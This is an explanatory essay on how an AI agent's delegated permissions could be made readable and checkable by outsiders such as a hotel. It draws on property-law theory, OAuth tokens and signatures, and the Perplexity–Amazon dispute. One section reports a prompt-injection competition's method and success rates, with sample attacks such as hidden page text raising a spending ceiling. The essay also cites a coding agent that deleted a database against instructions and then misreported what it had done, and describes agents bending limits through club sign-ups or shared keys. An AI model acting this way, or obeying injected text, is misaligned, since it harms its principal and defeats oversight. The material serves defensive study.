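# Making the permissions of AI agents readable and checkable by outsiders

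## What an AI agent's permissions are and who needs to read them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal someone has given it. People use agents to shop, book travel, handle customer complaints and write software, and much of that work takes place on systems that belong to someone else. An agent's permissions are statements of what it may do and under what conditions. Today, most of those statements are in places outsiders can't see, such as a chat window, a settings page or one company's access-control software. A permission is legible when someone with no earlier relationship to the person who granted it can find, understand and check it.

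A typical transaction has four parties, one of which is the agent itself. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for and gets its authority from. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. The third party is whoever the agent deals with, such as a shop, a bank, someone who gets an email, or another agent. Principal and provider are easy to confuse because the provider's servers often do the work. When a booking agent reserves a room, the principal is the customer who asked for the room and will pay for it, not the company that runs the agent.

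For example, a traveller might allow her agent to book one hotel room for up to $600 before 1 March, but not to disclose her passport data or appoint sub-agents (other agents that would do part of the job). At three in the morning, the agent sends a booking request to a hotel that has never met the traveller and has no contract with the agent's provider.

Before it gives up the room, the hotel wants to know whether it is dealing with an agent or a person, whom that party is acting for, and what it may do. The hotel also wants to know whether that permission still holds, since the traveller may have changed her mind an hour ago, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, combines most of these questions into one that every service faces: whether this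 agent may take this action, for this entity, at this time.

No general method yet exists for an agent to prove its authority for a specific action. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), issued in February on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included this problem among its open questions for industry. The first phase of the work was limited to agents inside enterprises and excluded external agents from untrusted sources, which is what the traveller's agent is to the hotel. NIST has since added consumer uses, and the design tenets it published in October cover both enterprise and consumer uses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). On liability, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a conference this autumn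 that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports. The hotel's best assurance today is therefore card regulation, which is unrelated to what the traveller told her agent.

### Liberties, claims, powers and immunities

People use "right", "permission" and "access" loosely, and a hotel that treats them as the same will draw wrong conclusions about what it can rely on. Lawyers have had more precise terms since 1913. In *Hohfeld on Rights*, the American legal scholar Hohfeld arranged legal relations in pairs, so that anything one party has is matched by a counterpart that the other party has.

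A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty to refrain. The traveller has told her agent to book a room, so the agent breaches no duty to her by booking one. A liberty obliges nobody else to do anything, so the hotel can turn the request away without wronging anyone, whether because it is full or because it does not want to deal with agents.

A claim is a right in the strict sense, which means that someone else has a corresponding duty. Once the hotel confirms the booking, the traveller has a claim to the room and the hotel has a duty to keep it for her.

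A power is the ability to change someone's legal position. When the agent confirms a room at $540, the traveller becomes liable to pay the hotel that amount. The counterpart to the agent's power is the traveller's exposure, meaning that someone else can change what she owes. The ban on sub-agents withholds the power to grant further powers. The traveller intends that a second agent recruited by the first should get no authority from her.

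An immunity is protection from such a change. The traveller can raise her $600 ceiling, but neither the hotel nor the agent can. If the hotel's web page contains hidden text that reads "the ceiling is now $900", the text may fool the agent, but it does not change what she permitted.

The distinction between liberty and power matters most in practice, because an agent can have one without the other. Suppose it books a room for $700, which is above the traveller's ceiling. It had no liberty to do so, but it may still have had the power, depending on what the law lets the hotel assume. If it did, the traveller owes the hotel $700 and has to seek any remedy from someone else. If the hotel had been able to read the ceiling, it would find it much harder to claim that it thought the ceiling was higher.

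All four relations hold between people and organisations, because software has no legal duties. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court called one shopping agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". "The agent's permission" is therefore shorthand for a permission that the principal normally holds and the agent exercises.

An access limit, by contrast, is a technical barrier on what the agent's software can reach. The traveller's card might have a credit limit of $5,000 while her permission stops at $600. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, makes the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorised to use them for. It also distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval,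 which is an explicit yes to one sensitive step or to a wider grant. If the only available room costs $640, the agent can ask for an approval. The survey adds that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. The agent may well be able to open the file with the traveller's passport number, perhaps to fill in a visa form for her, but that gives it no authority to pass the number to a hotel.

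### Signatures and tokens in outline

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorisation establishes whether the rules permit it. South explains that an agent requires two kinds of authentication: the agent's software has to prove its identity, and the human user has to log in and say that they want to delegate. Even then, the hotel could know for certain which agent it is dealing with, and on whose behalf, without knowing whether the traveller allowed $600 or $60.

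Much of the machinery rests on public-key signatures. The signer's software generates a linked pair of numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. From a message *m* and the private key it computes a short string, the signature:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that *m*. If someone changes $600 to $900 in the message, the check fails. Producing a valid signature without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computation, so the hotel can check a document without trusting the computers it passed through.

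A valid signature doesn't show who controls the key, whether that person was entitled to grant the permissions in the document, or whether they have since withdrawn them. A copy of the document also passes the same check as the original, so if the hotel needs to know that the document came from its rightful bearer, it has to ask for further proof, usually a fresh signature made with a key that the document names.

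An access token is a string that stands for a permission with a set scope and lifetime. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the usual way to obtain one. Many of the screens that ask whether an app may use your account are based on this standard. In the paper's example, a user wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts. She logs in and approves the request there, so the printing service never handles her password. The printing service receives proof of her approval and exchanges it for a token. It then presents the token to the photo site, which validates it and hands over the photos.

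The token can be a reference to a record of the permission held elsewhere, or it can contain the permission itself as signed data. Either way, the parties that read it have already made arrangements with each other. Even the software that carries the token usually can't interpret it, and Hardt's specification doesn't cover how the authorisation server and the service deal with each other. A hotel with no link to the authorisation server can't interpret a reference token, and a signed token gives it only a statement from an unknown party, in terms the hotel may not share. South judges that the framework works well inside a single domain of trust, such as one company's systems, but may fall short when agents cross between domains or work for long stretches without their user. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), its planned successor, was still a draft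 in October, although a leading protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools already relies on it. Researchers have also proposed authenticated delegation schemes, which Zhou and Zhang describe as linking users, agents and permission scopes through identity protocols of this kind.

### What a borrowed login hides

None of these mechanisms helps when people lend the agent their own login. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that giving agents personal and workplace credentials has quickly become a common way to let them access data and services.

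When the traveller logs in to a hotel-booking site, the site's server gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser attaches to every later request so that she need not log in again. The agent works through the same browser, so its requests carry the same cookie. The server uses the cookie to find the traveller's account and applies her own permissions, which have no $600 ceiling and no ban on disclosing a passport number. The agent's limits never leave her computer. If a booking for $900 comes in, the site cannot distinguish an agent that has exceeded its limit from a customer who chose a more expensive room. If the traveller says the next day that she didn't make the booking, the site's records will still attribute it to her.

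Fisher and Galluzzo describe the damage as a loss of accountability, especially for payments and health records, where the parties need to be able to show afterwards who did what. They think the problem is worst for consumer services, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a human. API keys and plain bearer tokens have faults similar to those of shared passwords. An API key, a fixed string that software sends to identify an account, typically opens the whole of a service and works for anyone who obtains it. A plain bearer token may be narrower in scope, but it also works for anyone who has it. They recommend remedies that already exist: short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that are valid at only one service, and protocols that tie a token to a key so that a thief cannot use it.

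Fourteen years ago Hardt gave much the same reasons for replacing shared passwords: the application gets far too much access, the owner can't limit that access or how long it lasts, a breach of any one application exposes everything the password protects, and the owner can't cut off one application without cutting off all of them. That people have gone back to sharing passwords with agents suggests they do it more for convenience than out of ignorance. A shared login already works on nearly every site without the site's cooperation. NIST acknowledges this when it writes that, for consumers, the secure option will also have to be the easy one.

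*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% used shared service accounts, and 36% gave an agent its own identity (the answers overlap). Only 32% could "very clearly" distinguish what agents had done from what people had done. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), drops the "very", which overstates the problem, and 69% of the same respondents agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its initiator or context. The survey's sponsor also sells identity management for agents. However, another Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in February, had similar findings, with 43% using or planning to use usernames and passwords for agents and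 44% static API keys. An outsider such as a hotel has much less information than these organisations, which were describing their own agents and had access to their own logs.

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how an agent's permissions can be hidden from the website it uses. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026), the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site; only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity chose not to add a label to the browser's requests that would have told Amazon an agent was active and let Amazon block it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court quoted above, lifted an injunction against the company. The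 court held that, on the record before it, the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with help from the agent. The ruling concerns computer-access statutes and leaves room for claims in contract and tort, as Mondaq notes. Its logic is sound enough for that purpose, but Amazon still has no way to learn what the account holder had allowed the agent to buy. A user might prefer this, because a site can easily block an agent that identifies itself.

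### Five tests of legibility

In place of the borrowed login, the hotel first needs a permission it can find. The permission must come with the request or be stored at an address that the hotel's software checks. An instruction in the traveller's chat history is not enough, however carefully she worded it, because the hotel can't find it there.

The permission has to be understandable, and the one in the example is ambiguous. "Before 1 March" could refer to the date of the booking or the date of the stay. "$600" may or may not include taxes, and could be the price per night or per week. If the provider runs payments through separate AI software, somebody has to decide whether that software counts as a sub-agent. A human receptionist would ask about these points, but two computer systems need to have agreed on the same interpretation beforehand.

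The statement has to be authentic, meaning that it comes from someone entitled to make it and that nobody has altered it on the way. A signature lets the hotel detect alteration. Entitlement is harder to check, because the hotel also needs a reason to connect the signing key with a person who can commit $600.

Information about the agent's permission has to be current. The traveller may have cancelled the trip, or the agent may have just booked a room across the street. Because the permission covers only one room, that booking would use it up, but the signed text wouldn't change and every signature on it would still verify.

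Finally, the hotel should be able to check the permission without knowing the holder. This is largely compatible with two of the hotel's own questions, for whom the agent acts and who answers for it, because the hotel doesn't need a name to take the booking. It needs assurance that some principal stands behind the request, that it will be paid, and that it can reach somebody in a dispute. It can learn the traveller's name when she arrives at the desk. She also has reason to hide her spending limit. A hotel that can read a limit of $600 has little reason to offer her the room at $540, so she wants it to learn only that $540 is within her limit.

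## How strangers can respect a right without knowing whose it is

People routinely respect the rights of strangers without knowing who they are. Someone walking through a car park leaves the cars alone without knowing who owns them, whether one was sold yesterday, or whether an owner still owes a bank half the price. He only needs to know that the cars aren't his. The example comes from the legal philosopher James Penner. *The Information Costs of Exclusion*, a 2024 article by Sarnoff in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes it as perhaps the canonical illustration of how property saves people the trouble of finding things out.

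The hotel would also like to be able to act correctly towards a traveller it can't identify. Property scholars disagree about why this is possible in the car park, and their explanations suggest different designs for an agent's permissions.

### Rights against one person and rights against everyone

The car owner has what lawyers call a right in rem, which binds everyone, including people who have never heard of her. A contract creates a right in personam, which binds only the people who made the contract. If she has promised a neighbour a lift to work every Friday, she has to keep the promise, but someone who buys the car from her does not.

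Strangers face the same difficulty with the traveller's permission to her agent as they do with a right against the world, although the permission is not such a right. In both cases they have to act on terms they did not help write.

People can agree to almost anything in a contract, but they can create only a limited number of kinds of property right. Merrill and Smith point out that a landowner can sell her land outright, lease it or grant it to someone for life, in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), which much of the later debate responds to. If she invents a new kind of interest, courts will generally treat it as one of the recognised kinds. Civil lawyers call this principle the *numerus clausus*, Latin for "the number is closed". Merrill and Smith argue that common-law countries follow it too, although lawyers there have no name for it.

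The leading English case is *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834). The buyers of an ironworks had promised, for themselves and all later owners, to get their limestone from a particular quarry and ship it on a particular railway. The court accepted the promise as a contract between the people who made it, but refused to enforce it against later owners. The judge, Lord Brougham, feared that if owners could attach terms they invented to land, a buyer could hardly find out what rights and duties came with any plot.

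Merrill and Smith (2001), in *The Property/Contract Interface*, also describe rights that fall between contract and property, held against either many identified people or a single unidentified person. The hotel's claim to payment from whoever is behind the booking agent would be a right against one unidentified person. In these cases they expect the law to make up for the missing information, either by encouraging disclosure or by fixing particular terms in advance.

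### Why an unusual right costs everyone

Merrill and Smith begin their explanation of the closed list with the number of people who have to understand a right against the world. Some need to understand it to avoid violating it, and others because they might want to buy it. Anything that makes such rights harder to understand therefore affects a great many people.

Their main example is a watch. Suppose a hundred people own watches, and one of them, Adam, sells Beth the right to use his on Mondays. This is fine as a contract. But suppose the law also treated it as a property right, so that anyone who later bought the watch from Adam would have to let Beth use it every Monday. If people heard that someone had sold a Monday right, but not who, anyone buying one of the hundred watches would have to ask whether Mondays were included. Buyers would also have to worry about other ways of dividing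 up a watch that nobody had thought of yet.

Part of this trouble costs Adam money, because his watch is worth less without the right to use it on Mondays, and he will have considered that when he set the price for Beth. Any difficulty for later owners of that watch also costs him money, because they will offer less for it. But he has no dealings with the people who buy and sell the other ninety-nine watches, so nothing makes him consider their extra work.

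Merrill and Smith illustrate this with invented numbers. The Monday right is worth $10 to Adam, and its existence costs each of the hundred owners $1 in extra checking. Adam gains $9, the others lose $99 between them, and the group is $90 worse off. More generally, if a right is worth *b* to its creator and costs each of *n* owners *c*, the creator will go ahead whenever *b* > *c*, but the group gains only if *b* > *nc*. With a hundred owners and a cost of $1 each, people will create every right that is worth between $1 and $100 to them, even though each one leaves the group worse off. The other owners could in theory pay Adam to drop the idea, but organising ninety-nine people would cost too much.

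On this account, the remedy is a short list of forms that courts will enforce. A buyer then only has to find out which form he is getting, and can ignore any arrangement that isn't on the list. Merrill and Smith think this matters most for features that people can't see. For example, a buyer looking at a watch can tell whether it is a Timex or a Rolex, but not whether it belongs to someone else on Mondays.

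A single form would be the easiest to learn, but it would stop people from doing many reasonable things with their property. Merrill and Smith call this harm "frustration costs". People can reduce them by combining standard forms. A lease "for the duration of the war", for example, leaves it unclear what the tenant has, and courts have interpreted such leases in several ways. A well-advised landlord can get nearly the same result from a ten-year lease that ends early if the war does. The best number of forms is the one at which the burden of extra checking that another form would place on strangers equals the frustration it would prevent. Merrill and Smith don't claim to know that number, but they expect it to rise when information becomes easier to get. Land registers allowed some loosening of the list, and Merrill and Smith predicted that new technology would loosen it further.

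### The rival account: verification

Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*, agree that property law responds to strangers' information costs. But they doubt that a longer list of forms makes the familiar ones harder to use. A new word doesn't make the rest of a language less useful, and two people transferring outright ownership needn't care that the law also has a name for some obscure alternative. Contract law also offers standard terms, which stay useful even though anyone may depart from them.

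They think the harder problem is finding out whether a description is true. Suppose a painter sells a picture but keeps the right to stop anyone from altering it. The collector who bought it sells it to a dealer without mentioning the painter's right. The dealer would have understood the right if he had heard about it, but he has only the collector's word for what he is buying. Neither the painter nor a judge who later has to settle the dispute can tell what the dealer knew. A contract avoids most of this because both sides sign the same text. In the watch example, this suggests that the words "except on Mondays" are clear enough, but that a buyer can't check whether they're true by examining the watch.

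On this view, the law mostly regulates what notice each kind of right requires. It provides easy ways to verify some rights and leaves people who want other rights to rely on contracts. The painter could make the first buyer promise to resell only to people who sign the same promise to her, with a penalty of half the sale price for breaking it. She could also put a notice on the back of the canvas. In the early 1970s, campaigners promoted a similar chain of contracts to give artists a share of resale prices. Binding strangers this way is possible but laborious, which shows that the difference between contract and property is partly one of effort.

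The recognised forms are good evidence for Hansmann and Kraakman's view. The dozen or so rights on the civil-law list, such as mortgages and rights over a neighbour's land, are broad classes, and the parties fill in the terms. If variety itself were the problem, one would expect the law to fix those terms too. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that most of the cost lies in setting up a way to verify a class of rights and teaching people about it. After that, a buyer has to check for mortgages anyway, and the number of kinds he might find makes little difference to him.

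Merrill and Smith had already answered a similar argument from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who would let landowners create any restriction they like as long as they record it. They replied that a recorded notice still takes work to read, and that searches of land registers can be long and prone to error. Their answer is fair for human readers faced with an oddly drafted document, and it shows how much of the disagreement depends on the effort of reading one more unfamiliar term.

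### What possession, labels and registers tell a stranger

A stranger needs no sign of a right if the same rule applies to every object of a kind. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that artists in France can't permanently sign away their right to object when an owner alters a work, so a buyer only has to know the law. In most American states before 1990, such a right bound an owner only if he had agreed to it. The car park is like the French system because one rule covers every car.

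Possession is the simplest sign. Under a pure rule of possession, whoever holds a thing has every right in it, and handing it over transfers them all. A stranger can apply this rule at a glance, but it doesn't allow leases or loans secured on goods. It doesn't even protect theft victims, so every legal system has supplemented it. The plain bearer tokens described earlier still follow the pure rule.

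A label shows a stranger that somebody else has a right in the thing, and sometimes what that right is. For a long time, American authors established their copyright by marking each copy. But often anyone who wants the terms has to get them from the parties, as with the heavy rocks the ancient Greeks put on mortgaged land and the plaques that leased airliners often carry. Labels can also fall off, and a buyer may overlook one or not know what it means.

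Whether a label survives depends on whom it helps. Hansmann and Kraakman note that a collector would take care to preserve a label saying that the artist waived her rights, but has no such reason to preserve one saying that she kept them. An agent's permission contains statements of both kinds. The agent's provider has good reason to show the hotel the line that allows spending up to $600, because the hotel may refuse the booking without it. The provider gains much less from showing the line that forbids the agent to disclose passport data. Perplexity's decision not to label its agent's requests to Amazon fits this pattern.

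A register keeps the sign of a right apart from the thing itself, so the current owner can't remove it. Registers suit land well, because a plot stays where it is and people can describe it reliably. Lenders in the United States also register their claims on goods. The entry needs to contain only the lender's name and address and a description of the goods, while the detailed terms stay in the loan contract. A stranger who consults the register therefore learns who holds the right but may not learn its terms, whereas in the car park he knows what he has to do but not whose right he is respecting.

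Registers can also determine whose right prevails. Schroeder and Carlson (2025), in *Property and Information*, explain this with a sale of land. The seller can write the deed on a napkin, and once the buyer accepts it, she owns the land. But until she records the deed, the seller can still sell the same land again and give the later buyer a better title than hers. Merrill and Smith mention a comparable rule in Japanese law, under which people can acquire a property right without registering it but have to register it to enforce it against third parties. A stranger can thus search a register to learn both which claims exist and which ones he has to worry about. Commercial registers in some countries do a similar job for the powers of human agents.

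All this costs money, including for people who don't benefit. Hansmann and Kraakman distinguish the costs of creating a right, the costs to people who don't want one but have to check for it, and the costs of running the system. An art register would help painters who want to control what happens to their work, but everyone buying a painting would have to search the register or accept some uncertainty. Hansmann and Kraakman would introduce such a system only if the savings to users, plus any increase in the value of the assets, exceeded the extra costs to everyone else.

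### Objections to the car park

Some critics deny that property has any special structure to explain. Hohfeld regarded a right against the world as a great many similar rights, one against every other person. Schroeder and Carlson recount that the American legal realists adopted his system in the early and middle twentieth century and came to treat property as a bundle of separate rights that lawmakers could take apart and reassemble. On that view, the standard forms are policy choices like any others. Some scholars like the bundle picture because it leaves the state free to change what owners may do.

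Merrill and Smith reply that the bundle picture leaves out the thing owned. The passer-by has duties to the owners because of the cars, so he doesn't need to know who the owners are or deal with them one by one. If every owner had her own list of permitted uses, everyone else would need enormous effort to understand and respect them all. An agent's permission, however, is such a list, and is much more like a bundle than a parked car. Reading it may take little effort if a computer does it, as long as the computer can interpret the terms correctly.

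Schroeder and Carlson also reject the bundle picture, but they use the car park against Merrill and Smith. The passer-by leaves cars alone because his parents taught him to respect other people's property, or because he fears punishment. He learned this long ago and can apply it to one more car without effort, and the owners don't have to tell him anything. Schroeder and Carlson argue that if nobody has to put effort into getting or giving information, the theory has little left to explain. But a childhood lesson is enough only because the rule is the same for every car. It wouldn't help if each owner had set different terms, so Merrill and Smith's theory would predict that the passer-by needs little effort here.

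Schroeder and Carlson are more persuasive about the watch. A buyer already has to consider whether a watch is stolen or rented, and they doubt that also considering Monday rights would add much work. Merrill and Smith simply assume a cost of $1 per owner. At five cents per owner, the total would be $5, and Adam's $10 gain would justify it.

They also deny that any rule against time shares in watches exists. They found no court that had refused to enforce such a time share, and they found a company that advertised a "timepiece timeshare". The company is weak evidence, since its customers paid an annual fee for a different luxury watch every couple of months, which sounds like an ordinary rental contract. They also argue that if the mere possibility of Monday rights is what worries buyers, the person who creates one does no additional harm. Even if that is so, only a general rule like the one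 Merrill and Smith defend could remove the possibility.

Sarnoff leaves aside buyers and standard forms and considers only people who are trying not to violate someone's rights. He separates the effort of learning a rule from the effort of applying it. "Drive safely" is as easy to learn as "stop at a red light", but the rule about red lights is easier to apply because a driver only has to look. People learn a rule once and apply it every time they act. If learning takes effort *L* and each use takes effort *a*, the total after *n* uses is *L* + *na*, so for a rule people use often, the effort of applying it soon matters more than the effort of learning it.

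The rule "keep off unless the owner agrees" is easy to learn, and easy to apply for anyone who keeps off. Anyone who wants to use the property has to find out what the owner has agreed to. This difficulty is easy to miss with parked cars, because strangers rarely need to use them and people who borrow a car usually get the key from its owner.

Sarnoff contrasts them with a box of books left on the pavement. If passers-by had to establish the owner's consent, many wouldn't bother, and the books would go to waste. A rule that lets anyone take household goods left on the pavement is easier to follow, because people can see where the goods are. He admits that the textbook rule still requires the owner to have meant to give the goods up, and he found no reported case about goods taken from a pavement. He applies similar reasoning to places open to the public, and defends New Jersey decisions that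 stop shopping malls from excluding people who hand out leaflets on social issues and stop casinos from excluding card counters.

Merrill and Smith have always accepted exceptions to the right to exclude, such as the ban on racial discrimination in places that serve the public. But Sarnoff's distinction shows a limit of the car park as a model for agents. The hotel wants to make a contract with the traveller, so it has to know that she has consented, that the consent came from her, and what it covers. Sarnoff identifies the same burdens for anyone who needs an owner's permission. The car park is a useful model only when the right response is to keep off, as it would be if the hotel came across her passport data and had no sign that she had agreed to share it.

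### Standard content or cheap verification

One lesson from property law is to standardise the permissions people can give an agent. The traveller would choose from a short menu, with an entry such as "one room, up to a stated total including taxes, for a stay that ends before a stated date". The hotel would have to set up its software only once for each entry. People whose wishes didn't fit would have to combine entries or go without. Merrill and Smith concede that property law has this drawback: people with good lawyers can nearly always get what they want from the standard forms, while others find that a court has forced their arrangement into a form they didn't intend.

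The other lesson is to let people write whatever terms they like and make those terms easy to verify. A signature already provides some of that verification, but it can't resolve an ambiguity such as the traveller's "before 1 March". Hansmann and Kraakman can treat understanding as the easier problem because they assume people who can read a contract and ask about it. A booking system can't always do either, so it needs at least some standard vocabulary, even if people can combine the words as they wish.

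How much to standardise depends on whom an unusual term burdens. The Monday right is a problem for other people because it would bind a buyer who had never heard of it. A hotel can turn down a booking if it can't interpret the permission, so odd wording mostly inconveniences the traveller who chose it. That is a reason to allow variety in what a permission grants. The case for a few standard forms is much stronger for restrictions that are meant to bind strangers. If the hotel were liable for accepting passport data that the agent had no authority to disclose, it would have to check every booking for such a ban, including those of travellers who had never imposed one.

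## How agents differ from passive objects

Strangers only have to leave a parked car alone, but they have to cooperate with an AI agent for it to be useful. The traveller's agent needs the hotel to hold a room for her, and on other errands it may need a bank to open an account or a supplier to accept an order.

### Leaving an agent alone and doing what it asks

*Property as the Law of Things* (Smith, 2012) describes two ways the law protects people's interest in using what they own. Under exclusion, the law draws a boundary around a thing and everyone else must keep off. The owner can then use it in many ways that the law doesn't have to list. Under governance, the law spells out what particular people may do, such as how much noise a factory may make next to a house. Governance can be much more precise, but people have to know more to follow it. Smith thinks property law therefore starts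 with exclusion and adds governance only where important uses conflict.

Strangers can avoid interfering with an agent, just as they can with a passive object. The hotel can refrain from breaking into the provider's servers, copying the agent's keys or hiding text in the hotel's web page to make the agent pay more. Whatever duties a country's law imposes, the hotel would owe them to the traveller or the provider, because software has no legal rights. But the hotel can comply without knowing who they are or what the traveller has permitted, and it remains free to turn the agent away.

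Confirming an agent's booking is a governance problem because the hotel must judge whom the agent acts for and what it may do. If the hotel misjudges either, it may hold a room that nobody pays for or charge a traveller who never agreed to the price. Refusing is safer, so if checking is expensive, a cautious hotel will refuse all agents, including those with valid authority.

Some forms of cooperation need less information than this. The hotel can show its prices to any agent, since it shows them to everyone. It needs to know more before it holds a room overnight, and even more before it discloses a guest's past bookings.

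### Routes, borders and false statements

Programmers normally fix a program's possible steps in code before it runs. An agent works out its steps as it runs, partly from text it reads, so Zhou and Zhang warn that permission for one route to a goal does not necessarily cover another. An agent's instructions can also be vague. South notes that ordinary apps receive button clicks and completed forms, which clearly record what the user wanted. An agent may receive a forwarded email thread or a photo of an invoice, and has to work out from that what the user has authorised.

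Suppose the only available room costs $640, or $590 for members of the hotel's club, and membership is free for the first month and $10 a month after that. The agent joins the club and books the room. This keeps the room under $600, but the traveller never agreed to a subscription and could hardly have listed every such workaround in advance. A similar example appears in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards. Someone who wants an agent to pay bills on time has to let it move money, and the same power would let it put the money into a risky investment. The user could make the agent ask before using each new permission, but people who get too many such questions start clicking OK without reading them.

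An agent also works across systems with different rules. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from confidential records, has another agent review it and emails the result. If the assistant processes the records on an outside company's servers, it also discloses them to that company, which requires separate permission. This complication doesn't arise in the car park, because a passer-by leaves cars alone for the same reason in Turin as in Lyon. But the hotel's booking form might require a passport number, because local law makes the hotel register its guests, when the traveller has forbidden her agent to disclose it. Both rules are reasonable, and neither the hotel nor the agent can waive the other's. The booking then fails unless the hotel's software can accept the number later, at the desk.

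An agent can also be wrong about its own permissions. It may have misread an instruction, lost track of one in a long conversation or made one up. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's main database despite an instruction to change nothing, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the data. That agent misreported its actions rather than its permissions, but a hotel that takes an agent's word has the same problem in both cases. Even when an agent is right, the hotel may be unable to confirm it. If the traveller raised her limit to $900 by phone this morning but the signed document still lists $600, the hotel should stick to $600 until it receives a new document.

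### Measuring how often outsiders divert agents

Unlike a passive object such as a parked car, an agent can act on instructions from strangers. It reads web pages and emails that they wrote, and its model takes in that text together with the user's instructions. If the text contains instructions too, the agent may follow them. NIST calls this agent hijacking, and security researchers call it indirect prompt injection.

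*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition to attack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, including makers of the tested models. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios, in which an agent used online tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The user gave the agent a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a separate automated judge scored the reply.

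The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

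Attackers in ordinary use would probably succeed less often. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks. But the headline figures leave out most cases in which an agent took the harmful action but revealed the attack in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate.

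Newer models resist prompt injection better. In July benchmarks cited in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. OpenAI's own tests suggest that Sol is most vulnerable to attacks in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77% of those in content that the agent processed. Even low rates matter when many agents read the same page. At a 0.2% success rate, a hostile page visited by 10,000 agents would divert about twenty of them.

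Some public web pages contain malicious instructions to AI systems. Google's researchers, who scan billions of pages a month, found 32% more of these instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found some that tried to trigger payments. Neither team saw signs of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

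The harmful actions in the competition stayed close to the agent's task. In one scenario, an agent that was checking for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user would miss it. In a similar attack, hostile text on a review site could steer the traveller's agent to a bad hotel that charges $595 and gives no refunds. The booking would be within every limit she set, so the hotel could check her permission perfectly and still accept it.

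### Helpers, copies and replacement models

Agents can delegate work to other agents. Srinivasan (2026), on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes a common design in which one agent splits up the user's request and passes the parts to specialised agents, often from different companies. Arbel and colleagues mention a model whose maker says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. The hotel may therefore be dealing with software that the traveller didn't choose, from a company she has never heard of.

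The traveller banned sub-agents, but Bucci and colleagues argue that such bans make things worse. An agent that wants help can share its secret key with a helper or pass on the helper's requests as its own, and either way the hotel's records show only the first agent. They would rather have agents delegate openly, with narrower permissions at each step, and treat the ban as a preference. This is a good argument if the aim is to find out later who did what, but a weaker one if the traveller wanted fewer companies to see her data. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a helper may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, so the hotel could receive a booking from a helper whose job has ended.

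The car park comparison fits even less well when an agent is copied, because a car can only be in one place. Anyone with access to an agent's files can make a second agent with the same memory, keys and permission to book one room. If one copy books a room at the hotel while the other books one across the street, both present a genuine signature. Asking for a fresh signature doesn't help, because each copy has the key needed to produce it.

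Bucci and colleagues compare lending an agent your login to giving a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub, which has the same faults. But they doubt that an agent's own identifier matters much to a third party. If someone drives into the back of your car, you want to know who will pay, and you can't learn that from the other car's serial number.

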